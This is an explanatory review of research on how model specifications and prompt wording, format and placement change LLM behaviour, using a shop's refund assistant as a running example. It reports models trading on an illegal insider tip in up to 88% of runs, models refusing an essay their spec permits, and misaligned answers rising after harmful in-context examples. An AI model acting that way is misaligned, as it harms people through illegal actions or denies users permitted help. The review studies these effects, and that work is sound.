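Zhang and colleagues tested whether such disagreement points to flaws in a specification, using OpenAI's Model Spec, then the only detailed public one. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and assessed the answers of the five OpenAI models. An answer failed if a majority of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 requests.

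| | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When the five models disagreed strongly with each other, all five failed their own specification on the same case 4.6 times as often. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of faults in the specification. Five very different answers should include an acceptable one, so if they all fail, the specification may rule out every possible answer.

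The table supports this less firmly than the ratio suggests, because high-disagreement requests produced more failures of every kind. Among requests where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6% of the random sample and 6.2% of the OpenAI sample, a small difference given the margins of error. Still, the models clearly tend to fail on the same requests. If the five had failed independently at equal rates, an 82.1% chance of at least one failure would imply only a 0.2% chance of all five failing. The cause could be a contradiction in the document, a weakness the models share, or an overly strict reading by the judges.

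Instructions can contradict each other when a request could serve either harm or legitimate research. Refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions", while helping may break the safety rules. Zhang and colleagues attribute this conflict to gaps in the Model Spec's "Stay in bounds" section, which doesn't name the risks in question. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had described that section as covering all the reasons its models should refuse.

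Agreement among models doesn't guarantee compliance either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers count this as a violation because, under the document, models should present any point on a spectrum of opinion. But models should also be factually accurate, so a reader could find support for either response, even though all five models refused.

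The judges agreed only moderately. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the answers, and κ for all three was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, compared with about 36% for each of the other two. When a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, for example, a model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out established science. The headline figure depends heavily on the choice of judges. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough.

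### Disagreement between models and between runs

Zhang and colleagues argue that a contradictory specification gives models inconsistent signals in training and so leaves more than one response open. If a model were about equally likely to give any of those responses, its answers would also vary from run to run. But D, like Dong and colleagues' ambiguity score, can be just as high when models resolve the conflict differently from each other and each gives the same answer on every run.

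Chance is also not the only reason the models differ. Only the five OpenAI models share the specification, and even those differ in size, training and release date. In the DRIP-R tests of ambiguous return policies, two runs of the same model agreed more often than runs of two different models. High disagreement between models is therefore a good way to find requests worth repeating, but it doesn't replace repeating them.

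OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. The revision also updates the chain of command and drops much of the detailed style guidance. The failure rates above apply to the older text and to older models such as GPT-4o and o3, and the revised version may do better or worse.

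Any change may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases, where principles conflict. OpenAI also concedes, in a passage quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

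### When earlier replies contradict the instruction

An order of authority among instructions doesn't cover a model's own earlier replies, since nobody issued them as instructions. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured how strongly such replies compete with an instruction. The user's first message gave an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then inserted between 1 and 50 questions, each with an "EU" reply they had written themselves, before asking a new question and letting the model answer.

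They tested 13 models at 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions for each. Five of the instructions required a fixed text like "USA", and eight required a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The switch point below is the smallest number of contrary replies at which a model followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed text: followed | Switch point | Tasks: followed | Switch point |
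|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Across all 13 models, adherence averaged 27% for fixed texts and 43% for tasks. (Elsewhere, the paper reports 17% adherence and a switch point of 2 for GPT-5.2 on fixed texts, but this difference doesn't change the overall findings.) General ability didn't predict which models resisted the pattern on fixed texts.

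Training also affected the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-text instructions that matched its training, such as saying that it loves being helpful or that the earth is round, but 6% of those that told it to say the opposite.

A switch point doesn't measure how much a model's behavior varies when the same conversation is repeated. The 35 trials at each length used different questions at temperature zero, so a rate of 50% means that half the question sets produced each outcome. Any one conversation might still end the same way every time. The researchers repeated the test on six models at temperature 1. Average adherence fell by 5 points, and the ranking hardly changed. Sonnet 4.6 fell the most, from 41% to 26%.

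### Why tasks hold better than fixed texts

With a task, unlike a fixed text, the model has to deal with the content of the question, and its replies vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these two differences with two further instructions. One was to label each question "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces a one-word reply. The other was to write a few sentences about a random animal or a random geography topic, whatever the question was.

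| Instruction followed | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text ("USA") | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word label | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts | 40–42% | 79–94% | 51–73% |
| Tasks, average | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Free text helped Gemma and GPT-5.2 a lot, but having to read the question helped them only a little. The researchers conclude that variety in the replies helps models keep following the instruction. A model can continue a series of identical one-word replies by copying a token, but it can't continue varied sentences so simply. However, the random facts were also longer and more natural than a single word, so the experiment doesn't show that variety alone made the difference. Llama showed the reverse pattern, which the researchers can't firmly explain.

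For the shop, this suggests that identical replies are a greater danger than varied ones. If the assistant has answered "Please contact support" eight times in a row, it may be more likely to ignore an instruction to look up the order than it would be after eight different but equally unhelpful replies.

Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. GPT-5.2's adherence on tasks rose from 57% to 92%, and that of Hermes 4, an open model, rose from 4% to 60%. In one trace, however, Hermes wrote that the earlier "EU" replies were mistakes and that it would answer "USA" from then on, but then answered "EU". In another, it inferred from the earlier French replies that the user had probably meant French all along. That inference is a mistake in this experiment but could be sensible in a real conversation.

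### Telling the model about the conflict

Camassa and Shiller also tried telling the model that they had written the earlier replies, that this would stop at some point, and that the model should still follow the original instruction. They compared six models with and without this hint on the "USA" task. Adherence rose from 14% to 54% for Gemma 3 12B, from 8% to 35% for Gemma 3 27B and from 73% to 90% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by less than 10 percentage points.

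Llama 3.3 70B's success rate fell from 100% to 52% with the hint. This drop reduced the average gain to only 8 points, with an uncertainty interval from −25 to 41. The researchers attributed the drop to noise from having 15 trials at each length. That seems unlikely, because a fall from 15 successes out of 15 to 8 would be rare by chance even at a single length, and the 52% is an average over many lengths. The hint may have harmed the one model that didn't need it, so an operator should test such a hint before relying on it.

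Labels on earlier text can matter as much as its content. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put examples of bad behavior into a model's context and measured how often its later answers were misaligned. Question-and-answer pairs had no effect when they were labeled as negative examples or as someone else's conversations. When the prompt asked the model to continue in the preceding style, the share of misaligned answers rose from 3.9% to 52.3% if the examples were logs of an assistant's replies, and from zero to 68.0% if they were documents. An operator who passes old transcripts to the refund assistant could therefore label them as records of past cases, to make the model less likely to imitate them.

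## Changes of wording, format and position that keep the meaning

A shop can write the same rule as "Look up the order before you reply" or "Before you reply, look up the order". It can also put the rule in a bulleted list, print it in capitals or move it to the end of the prompt. An employee would read all of these as the same rule, but each version gives a language model different tokens, so the probabilities of its possible replies may change. Most experiments on such changes compare wordings, and only a few repeat each wording often enough to show how much of the difference is run-to-run variation.

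### Punctuation and layout

Concern about formatting goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which changed only the separators, spacing and capitalization of prompts for classification tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format. According to Eliav, the gap reached 76 percentage points on some models. The review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompt for Llama 2 70B, which scored 9% with the worst one. These models are now several generations old, and rigid scoring probably inflated some of the gaps.

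In newer tests, stray characters hurt small models far more than the strongest ones. Romanou and colleagues padded test questions with spaces, quotation marks, line breaks and similar characters. Averaged over six benchmarks, the worst padding lowered accuracy by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. They ran each version once and picked the largest drop among several kinds of padding, so chance could account for much of the two smaller figures.

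The best recent evidence on instruction layout comes from Eliav's essay-writing test, which presented 10 to 160 rules as markdown (headings and bullets), plain text, flowing prose or a table. No model did reliably better with markdown, and one Qwen model did reliably better with plain text. Layout mattered more when models had to find facts in a long document. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats, but the best format for one model and length could be the worst for another. Eliav ran 20 trials of each combination of rules, layout and placement, which makes the averages more reliable but doesn't show how often a single prompt gives different results.

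### Paraphrase

Accuracy on test questions is a poor measure of how wording affects a model's behavior. Scheurer and colleagues published a more useful scenario in 2024, in which a model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company, receives an illegal insider tip and must decide whether to trade on it. In a later experiment, researchers tested 36 versions of the scenario, varying names, sentence structure, punctuation or the whole text. They ran each version 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7.

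Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B consistently refused to trade on the tip. The other four models (DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B) were extremely sensitive to wording. Three of them never broke the law under one formulation and broke it in 70% to 88% of runs under another. For Llama, a different company name was enough to change the rate:

| Company name | Runs with insider trading | Self-agreement |
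|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% | 79% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% | 65% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% | 50% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the rates. The name changed both how often Llama broke the law and how consistent its repeated runs were.

The researchers also ran the original wording six times, with 300 trials each, a control that most other experiments lack. The rates differed far less between these runs than between wordings. With 300 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain a 45-point gap.

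Some of the changes did affect the meaning, though. One rewrite called the agent "Gekko", the name of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*, and some versions slightly altered the size of the losses. The four models broke the law more often under the published wording than they did on average under the variants, perhaps because the variants lost some cue or because the models had trained on text about the published scenario.

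*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports much less sensitivity to wording. Its prompts ask which of two things a model would deal with first, such as an unframed watercolor in the rain or a dog in a waterproof coat. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected and ran each of the remaining 262 four times. In four models, they found no statistically reliable change in how often the model put the living creature first.

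The two results are compatible because the insider-trading experiment is a search for the most extreme wordings of one scenario, while the other averages over hundreds of prompts, where opposite shifts can cancel out. A developer with one important rule is closer to the first case.

Larger models and models that reason aren't always steadier. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a robot followed an instruction, based on its recorded movements. Within each model family, larger models tended to switch between "success" and "failure" more often when the researchers paraphrased the instruction. Turning on reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrasing, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model more sensitive. These results compare verdicts across wordings, so testing more paraphrases gives a model more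 chances to switch.

### Specific terms and action words

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tried to find out which words make a prompt robust. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, two by each of these methods:

- rewording the instruction thoroughly
- surrounding it with irrelevant background
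- changing its style, for example to that of a legal contract
- making it vaguer, with words such as "roughly" and "if applicable"
- adding typos and messy spacing

Together with the originals, this made 132,000 prompts. Qwen-Plus answered each one, and Grok 4 Fast scored the eleven answers for each instruction from 1 to 100. Xie and colleagues then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each set of eleven scores. Across the 12,000 instructions, the best-fitting line was

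mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

with an R² of 0.70, so instructions with higher scores had a much smaller spread. They call this a scaling law and argue that quality and robustness come from the same features of language.

A ceiling on the scores could produce the same line. Suppose a good answer gets 93.6 points, and five of the eleven versions always lead to one. The other six, which have vague wording, irrelevant background or typos, lose *d* points each, where *d* differs between instructions. Then

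mean = 93.6 − 6d/11

standard deviation = d√30 / 11

and therefore

mean = 93.6 − 1.095 × standard deviation

This is almost exactly the reported line. The example is invented, so it doesn't prove that the real scores arose this way. But it shows that when scores can't rise much above a ceiling, the mean and the spread both largely measure how many points the worse versions lose.

Some of the variants also change the meaning. For the vaguer versions, Gemini was instructed to make the task look less strict and more open-ended. The judge scored answers against the original instruction, so an answer that took "roughly" seriously could lose points.

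Xie and colleagues also don't describe a baseline in which the same prompt runs eleven times. Some of the spread in scores must come from sampling, and some probably comes from the judge, because they told it to give different scores to answers with even subtle differences. Even eleven equally good answers would therefore have received somewhat different scores. The measured differences between wordings include an unknown amount of run-to-run variation and scoring noise.

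To find wording associated with robustness, Xie and colleagues looked for words and phrases that were unusually common in the 3,247 instructions with an above-median mean and a below-median spread. The two kinds that stood out were technical vocabulary, such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast" and "step-by-step explanation". They suggest that "validate function parameters" is more robust than "check the inputs" because it leaves less room for interpretation.

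That is plausible, but the comparison is between different tasks. "Algorithm" appears mostly in programming instructions, and Qwen-Plus may simply be good at programming. Survey researchers have the same difficulty separating the effect of a question's wording from the effect of its topic.

The rewriting test is stronger evidence because it changes the prompts. An automated agent added technical terms and explicit directions to prompts for six kinds of tasks, with 2,000 samples for each. The judge's scores changed as follows:

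| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Adding directions reduced the spread of scores on all six tasks, including by about 40% for code and 53% for creative writing, but the mean score for creative writing also fell by 8%. Xie and colleagues explain that the added directions rule out the best answers along with the worst.

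The ceiling on scores may account for much of the improvement on code. In the main data, instructions with a mean 6 points higher have a standard deviation about 4 points lower, and on code the standard deviation fell by 5 points. The ceiling can't explain the results for health and creative writing, where the spread halved even though scores moved away from the ceiling, so the rewriting evidently does make answers more alike.

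But it does so by adding requirements. In the paper's example, "Write a python function to sort a list" allows any sorting method, and the improved prompt names QuickSort. This fills a gap in the instruction, as in the experiments on underspecification, rather than just rewording it. The shop could expect a similar gain from replacing "deal with the complaint" with "look up the order, then state the refund date", as long as it wants every complaint handled that way.

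### Negative phrasing

A writer can often turn a requirement into a prohibition without changing what it demands. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested this with 100 short questions that a model had to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They tried a dozen ways of stating the limit and ran each prompt three times. With "Answer using exactly N words", the models complied about half the time. Other wordings changed that rate by these amounts:

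| Wording | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | −12.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | −18.2 |
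| Avoid using any number of words other than N | −20.5 |
| Use no word count except N | −30.5 |

The third and seventh rows come from nine models and the rest from eleven. When the researchers ran the basic wording again, average compliance was 49.2%, compared with 49.5% the first time, so the larger differences come from the wording. The rerun doesn't show whether the same prompts succeeded both times.

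Negation can't be the whole cause, because two of the negative wordings barely lowered the score and a purely positive one lowered it by 18 points. A different pattern fits every wording in the test, including two not shown here. The three that keep the phrase "exactly N words" score within 7 points of the basic version, while the eight that break it up score at least 8.6 points lower. Perhaps the phrase is so common in training data that models handle it better than wordings that mean the same thing. This pattern was noticed only after the results were in, so it needs a separate test.

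Unclear meaning doesn't explain the losses either. All five human annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet this wording lowered compliance by 12 points. Wording also affected which model did best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the basic version and fifth with "Use no word count except N".

Zhan and colleagues found an even larger effect when a given word had to appear exactly once. Across six models, compliance fell from 77.4% with a positive wording to 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. When the models failed, they usually left the word out, as if the instruction had banned it, and seldom repeated it. In a test that required valid JSON and nothing else, however, the "avoid" wording raised compliance from 13.1% to 20.6%, so the direction of the effect depends on the task.

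Plain bans on a word have no equally simple positive version. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), three small models had to describe a word without using certain others, as in the party game Taboo. When the models weren't told which words were forbidden, only 25% to 34% of their descriptions avoided them. Putting the ban in the prompt greatly reduced the errors, and software that blocked the forbidden words during generation nearly eliminated them.

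*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases where a ban on a word fails, such as a model that answers "Paris" when told to name the capital of France without using that word. In 27% of failures, the ban raised the word's probability, which fits the popular explanation that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. In the rest, the ban lowered the probability too little or made no difference. The Paris question is also harder than Taboo because the banned word is the natural answer, while a description can be worded in many other ways. This suggests giving the model an acceptable alternative. For instance, if the shop forbids its assistant to promise a refund date, it could also state what the assistant should tell customers who ask for one.

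### Capitals and other emphasis

Writers often put important rules in capitals. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found that capitalized words got more attention in every text model they tested without a reasoning phase. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes to the model's calculation.

Capitalizing the words that contained the answer drew more attention to them and raised accuracy by up to 9 points. Alternating capitals, as in "wRoNg", drew even more attention but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by up to 14 points. In text models that reason before answering, accuracy usually changed by less than half a point.

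The gains provide little evidence about instructions, because the researchers capitalized the correct answer, which in a multiple-choice question amounts to showing the model which option is right. The experiment also compares versions of a text and doesn't measure variation between repeated runs.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) comes closer to normal practice. Its prompt puts a formatting rule under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ends with a reminder to follow it. The paper tests the heading and the reminder together, so its results can't isolate the effect of the capitals. There is therefore little direct evidence that capitals make a current model follow a rule more reliably, and there is some reason to doubt that they do for reasoning models.

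### Early and late placement

No single position works best for all models. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) looked at lists of up to about 20 constraints and found that most models followed constraints near the start more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with those near the end. For Claude and Gemini, compliance jumped at position 19 and fell sharply at position 20. There is no obvious reason for such a large difference between neighboring positions, so the finer details of these results may be noise.

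Eliav's test also compared rules in the system prompt with the same rules in the user's message. At 160 rules, this placement mattered at least as much as the layout for four of the five models. Two models did better with the rules in one place, two did better with them in the other, and the fifth showed no difference. Part of this effect may come from the authority that some models give the system prompt rather than from position itself.

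Zhan and colleagues attribute the 18-point loss for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" to the number coming late in the sentence, but their own control makes this doubtful. The number is the tenth word in the control, "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", and the twelfth in the worse version. A shift of two words seems too small to explain the further 11.5-point loss, and the separation of "N" from "words" is at least as likely a cause.

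All these results compare average compliance at different positions, so it is still unclear whether a badly placed rule also makes repeated runs less consistent. The shop would need to test its most important rules in both positions on the model it uses, and test them again when it changes models.

### Two accounts of why small changes matter

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a model as a mathematical function. At each layer, a prompt corresponds to a list of numbers, or vector, *h*. If two prompts with the same meaning have the vectors h₀ and h₁, a first-order Taylor approximation gives the change in the log probability of a next token *y*:

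log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here *g* is the gradient, which describes how quickly the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. The size of the change can't exceed the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the vectors:

|change| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the gradient has length 0.02 and the vectors are 70 apart, the limit is 1.4, so the token's probability could differ by a factor of up to e^1.4, or about 4. Two prompts are certain to give nearly the same result only if the gradient's length or the distance between the vectors is very small.

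Liu and Chu studied eleven small models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the representations of prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

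The contrast is less clear than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. Two such vectors can't be more than 2 apart, so the distances of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Those distances could grow just because the vectors get longer from layer to layer. The approximation is also reliable only for small changes, and an upper limit doesn't show how large the actual change is. They found that models with a higher limit scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, at least within the same model family. Sensitivity also fell when they removed the difference between two prompts' vectors at one layer, though this is close to what one would expect from making the vectors equal.

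The account is most useful for ranking kinds of changes. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, typos moved the vectors furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitalization and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Typos break familiar words into unusual tokens, while these paraphrases left most tokens unchanged. Romanou and colleagues found that typos and spacing errors generally did more harm than paraphrases in larger models, which fits this order.

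Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, instead break a model's output into contributions from combinations of words. They start with the log odds of the correct answer, v = log(p / (1 − p)), and recompute it with different words hidden. For two words, the interaction is

I = v(both shown) − v(only the first) − v(only the second) + v(neither)

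In "He is a green hand", "green hand" means a beginner, a meaning neither word has alone. If the model's score for "beginner" is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with only "green", 0.2 with only "hand" and 2.0 with both, the interaction is 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.7. The same method extends to larger groups of words, and all the contributions add up to the model's score.

In one example, a model was asked which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made it switch from the right answer to a wrong one. The contribution of the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across models, when a template change altered the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed direction. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions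 changed substantially.

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed in details such as capitals and separators. Four factors reduced sensitivity:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses
- a larger number of parameters
- a dense design, which uses the whole network for every token instead of routing it through selected parts
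- examples in the prompt, with most of the benefit coming from the first one

Prompt writers control only the last of these four factors. The robot-scoring models are an exception to the finding on size. All four factors worked mainly by stabilizing interactions between a few words, while interactions between many words remained unstable. A rule that depends on several conditions at once might therefore be more fragile than a short one, but the study didn't test such rules.

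The decomposition adds up to the output for any model, so it describes a change without proving what caused it. It also counts internal changes that a user would never notice. Neither account measures differences between repeated runs.

Log odds help explain why some models seem unaffected by rewording. In the insider-trading experiment, changing the company name from Meridian to Phoenix raised Llama's violation rate from 43% to 88%, a tenfold increase in the odds. If a model breaks the law once in 10,000 runs, the same increase would raise its rate to about one in 1,000, and a test with 300 runs would most likely show no violations under either name.

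## Fixed rules, stated reasons, examples and personas

A writer who knows what an assistant should do still has to choose a form for the instruction. Suppose the shop wants its refund assistant to hand some complaints to a human and handle the rest itself. The shop could write this as a fixed rule, a principle with its reason, a few worked examples, or a persona, which describes the kind of person the model should act as.

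### One requirement in four forms

Here are the four versions, with their results for two complaints that the writer didn't have in mind:

| Form | Instruction | A $250 coat arrives in the wrong color | A $40 heater scorches a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Hand over every complaint about an item that cost more than $200. | Hand over | Keep |
| Principle with reason | Hand over a complaint if a mistake would be hard to undo, because staff can check facts that you can't. | Probably keep | Probably hand over |
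| Worked cases | A $900 laptop won't start: hand over. A $15 mug is chipped: replace it. A $60 lamp gave someone a shock: hand over. | Unclear | Probably hand over |
| Persona | You are an experienced support agent who knows when to call a manager. | Up to the model | Up to the model |

The rule leaves only small questions open, such as whether the price includes delivery, but it sends a simple exchange to the staff and leaves the assistant to handle a possible fire hazard. The principle comes closer to what the shop cares about, but the model has to judge how hard a mistake would be to undo. The worked cases settle complaints that resemble them. The coat resembles the laptop in price and the mug in how easily the shop can put things right, and the list doesn't show which similarity matters. The persona gives almost no guidance on the decision, so the model has to rely on whatever its training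 associates with experienced agents.

The form of an instruction also affects stability. Suppose the assistant always follows the rule, which gives the wrong result for 6% of complaints, but with the principle it decides each complaint correctly in 94% of runs. Both versions are right 94% of the time, but self-agreement, the chance that two runs on the same complaint reach the same decision, is 100% with the rule and 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 89% with the principle.

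### Rules and standards in law

Legal scholars have long compared rules with standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers settle a rule's content before anyone acts, whereas a court settles a standard's content afterwards, when it judges a particular driver.

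A rule therefore costs more to write, because someone has to work out in advance which speeds are dangerous. Once it exists, drivers can easily learn what it demands and different courts will apply it alike. A standard is cheap to write and can take account of fog or an empty road, but every driver and every court has to work out what it means. If *D* is the cost of drafting and *A* the cost of applying the law to one case, a rule becomes cheaper overall once the number of cases exceeds

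n = (D_rule − D_standard) / (A_standard − A_rule)

If the shop needs ten hours to write a good rule and one hour to write a standard, the rule takes nine hours, or 540 minutes, longer to write. If staff take three minutes longer to apply the standard to each complaint, the rule saves time overall after 540/3 = 180 complaints.

This calculation is different for a language model, because applying a standard takes little extra computation. But the model may still apply the standard differently from one run to the next, and its decisions take more work to check. A reviewer can see at a glance whether an item cost more than $200, whereas deciding whether a mistake would have been hard to undo requires thinking through the whole complaint.

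### The constitution and the Model Spec

Model developers face the same choice on a larger scale. The 2023 constitution that He and colleagues tested was a list of short principles. Its successor, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is mostly explanation of how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and it compares rules with judgment. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder for a user to manipulate the model. But they often fail in situations their writers didn't foresee.

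Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, and Askell and colleagues accept that this makes the model somewhat less predictable. They think rules make the most sense when errors would be severe, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. They try to explain even the rules they keep, because they want the model to understand its situation well enough to construct those rules itself.

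Part of their argument is that training a narrow behavior into a model can change much else about it, though they present this as their current understanding. If a model learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't help the person, it may also learn that it is the kind of assistant that protects itself first. If they are right, an unexplained rule could affect unrelated conversations.

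OpenAI relies more on explicit guidance. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes several kinds. Hard rules set limits that users and developers can't override, while defaults apply until someone asks for something else. Lists of considerations help the model decide in gray areas. Before taking an action with side effects, for instance, it should consider whether the action is reversible and proportionate to the task. Worked examples show how some of the principles apply.

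OpenAI argues that intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but can't determine which values should win when they conflict. "Be honest" is a good value, for example, but it doesn't settle every decision. A good rule should let one reader write an answer that another reader recognizes as allowed or forbidden. Even if people agree on a rule in this way, a model could still apply it erratically. OpenAI also writes that specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts, but gives no measurement of the effect. In its published test scenarios, newer models comply more often than older ones, but these results can't show whether rules, reasons or examples caused the improvement.

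The October 2026 revision gives judgment a larger role. OpenAI wants its models to handle situations that their instructions don't address, and under the new text, they should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request. The revision also limits this judgment. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. Askell and colleagues set a similar limit for Claude. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should try to fix it that way.

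So the Model Spec and the constitution sometimes lead to the same behavior in different ways. But Mowshowitz thinks they have moved further apart, because the Model Spec still consists of principles for action while the constitution emphasizes character. The revision dropped much of the text about loving humanity and being curious as "style guidance", and he objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

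They also differ in whom they address. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for the model. OpenAI calls people the primary audience of its Model Spec, although an earlier edition, *Model Spec* (2025), described everything after its overview as direct instructions to the model. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on such choices, and they list eight open problems.

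### Reasons in training and in a prompt

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on their own documents. Training changes the model itself, so the text no longer has to be in the prompt. A shop can't train Claude or GPT on its refund policy this way. It can only put the policy in a prompt, which the model processes again in every conversation.

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to recall a safety policy and reason about it without seeing it in the prompt. The researchers gave a model the relevant policy, collected its reasoning and answers, and then trained on that material with the policy removed from the prompt. The trained model was better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards and at handling unfamiliar kinds of request, and it refused fewer harmless requests. These are average results for a training method, and they don't show whether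 a policy that gives reasons works better than one that doesn't.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic is more relevant to the form of instructions. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu and colleagues (2023) trained models with roughly one principle, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became generally harmless and stopped expressing a desire for power, which the principle doesn't mention. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms. This supports the claim that a broad principle can cover cases nobody listed, at least when it guides training. But the experiment varied how specific the principles were, and it also measured average behavior rather than the spread between runs.

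Stating a reason in a prompt could make behavior more or less stable. Suppose the shop's rule is to hand over only "serious" complaints, and the assistant hands over the complaint about the scorched table in 60% of runs, so self-agreement is 52%. If the shop adds that staff need to see anything that might hurt someone, the assistant might hand over the complaint in 95% of runs, which would raise self-agreement to about 90%.

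In the coat example, giving a reason could make behavior less consistent. With the $200 rule alone, the assistant might refer the exchange to a human in 98% of runs, for a self-agreement of 96%. If the shop explains that the rule exists because some mistakes are hard to undo, the model may conclude in 30% of runs that a simple exchange doesn't need a human. Self-agreement then falls to 58%, even though the new decisions may be more sensible. A reason probably makes behavior more stable when the rule doesn't settle a case, and less stable when the reason and the rule support different decisions.

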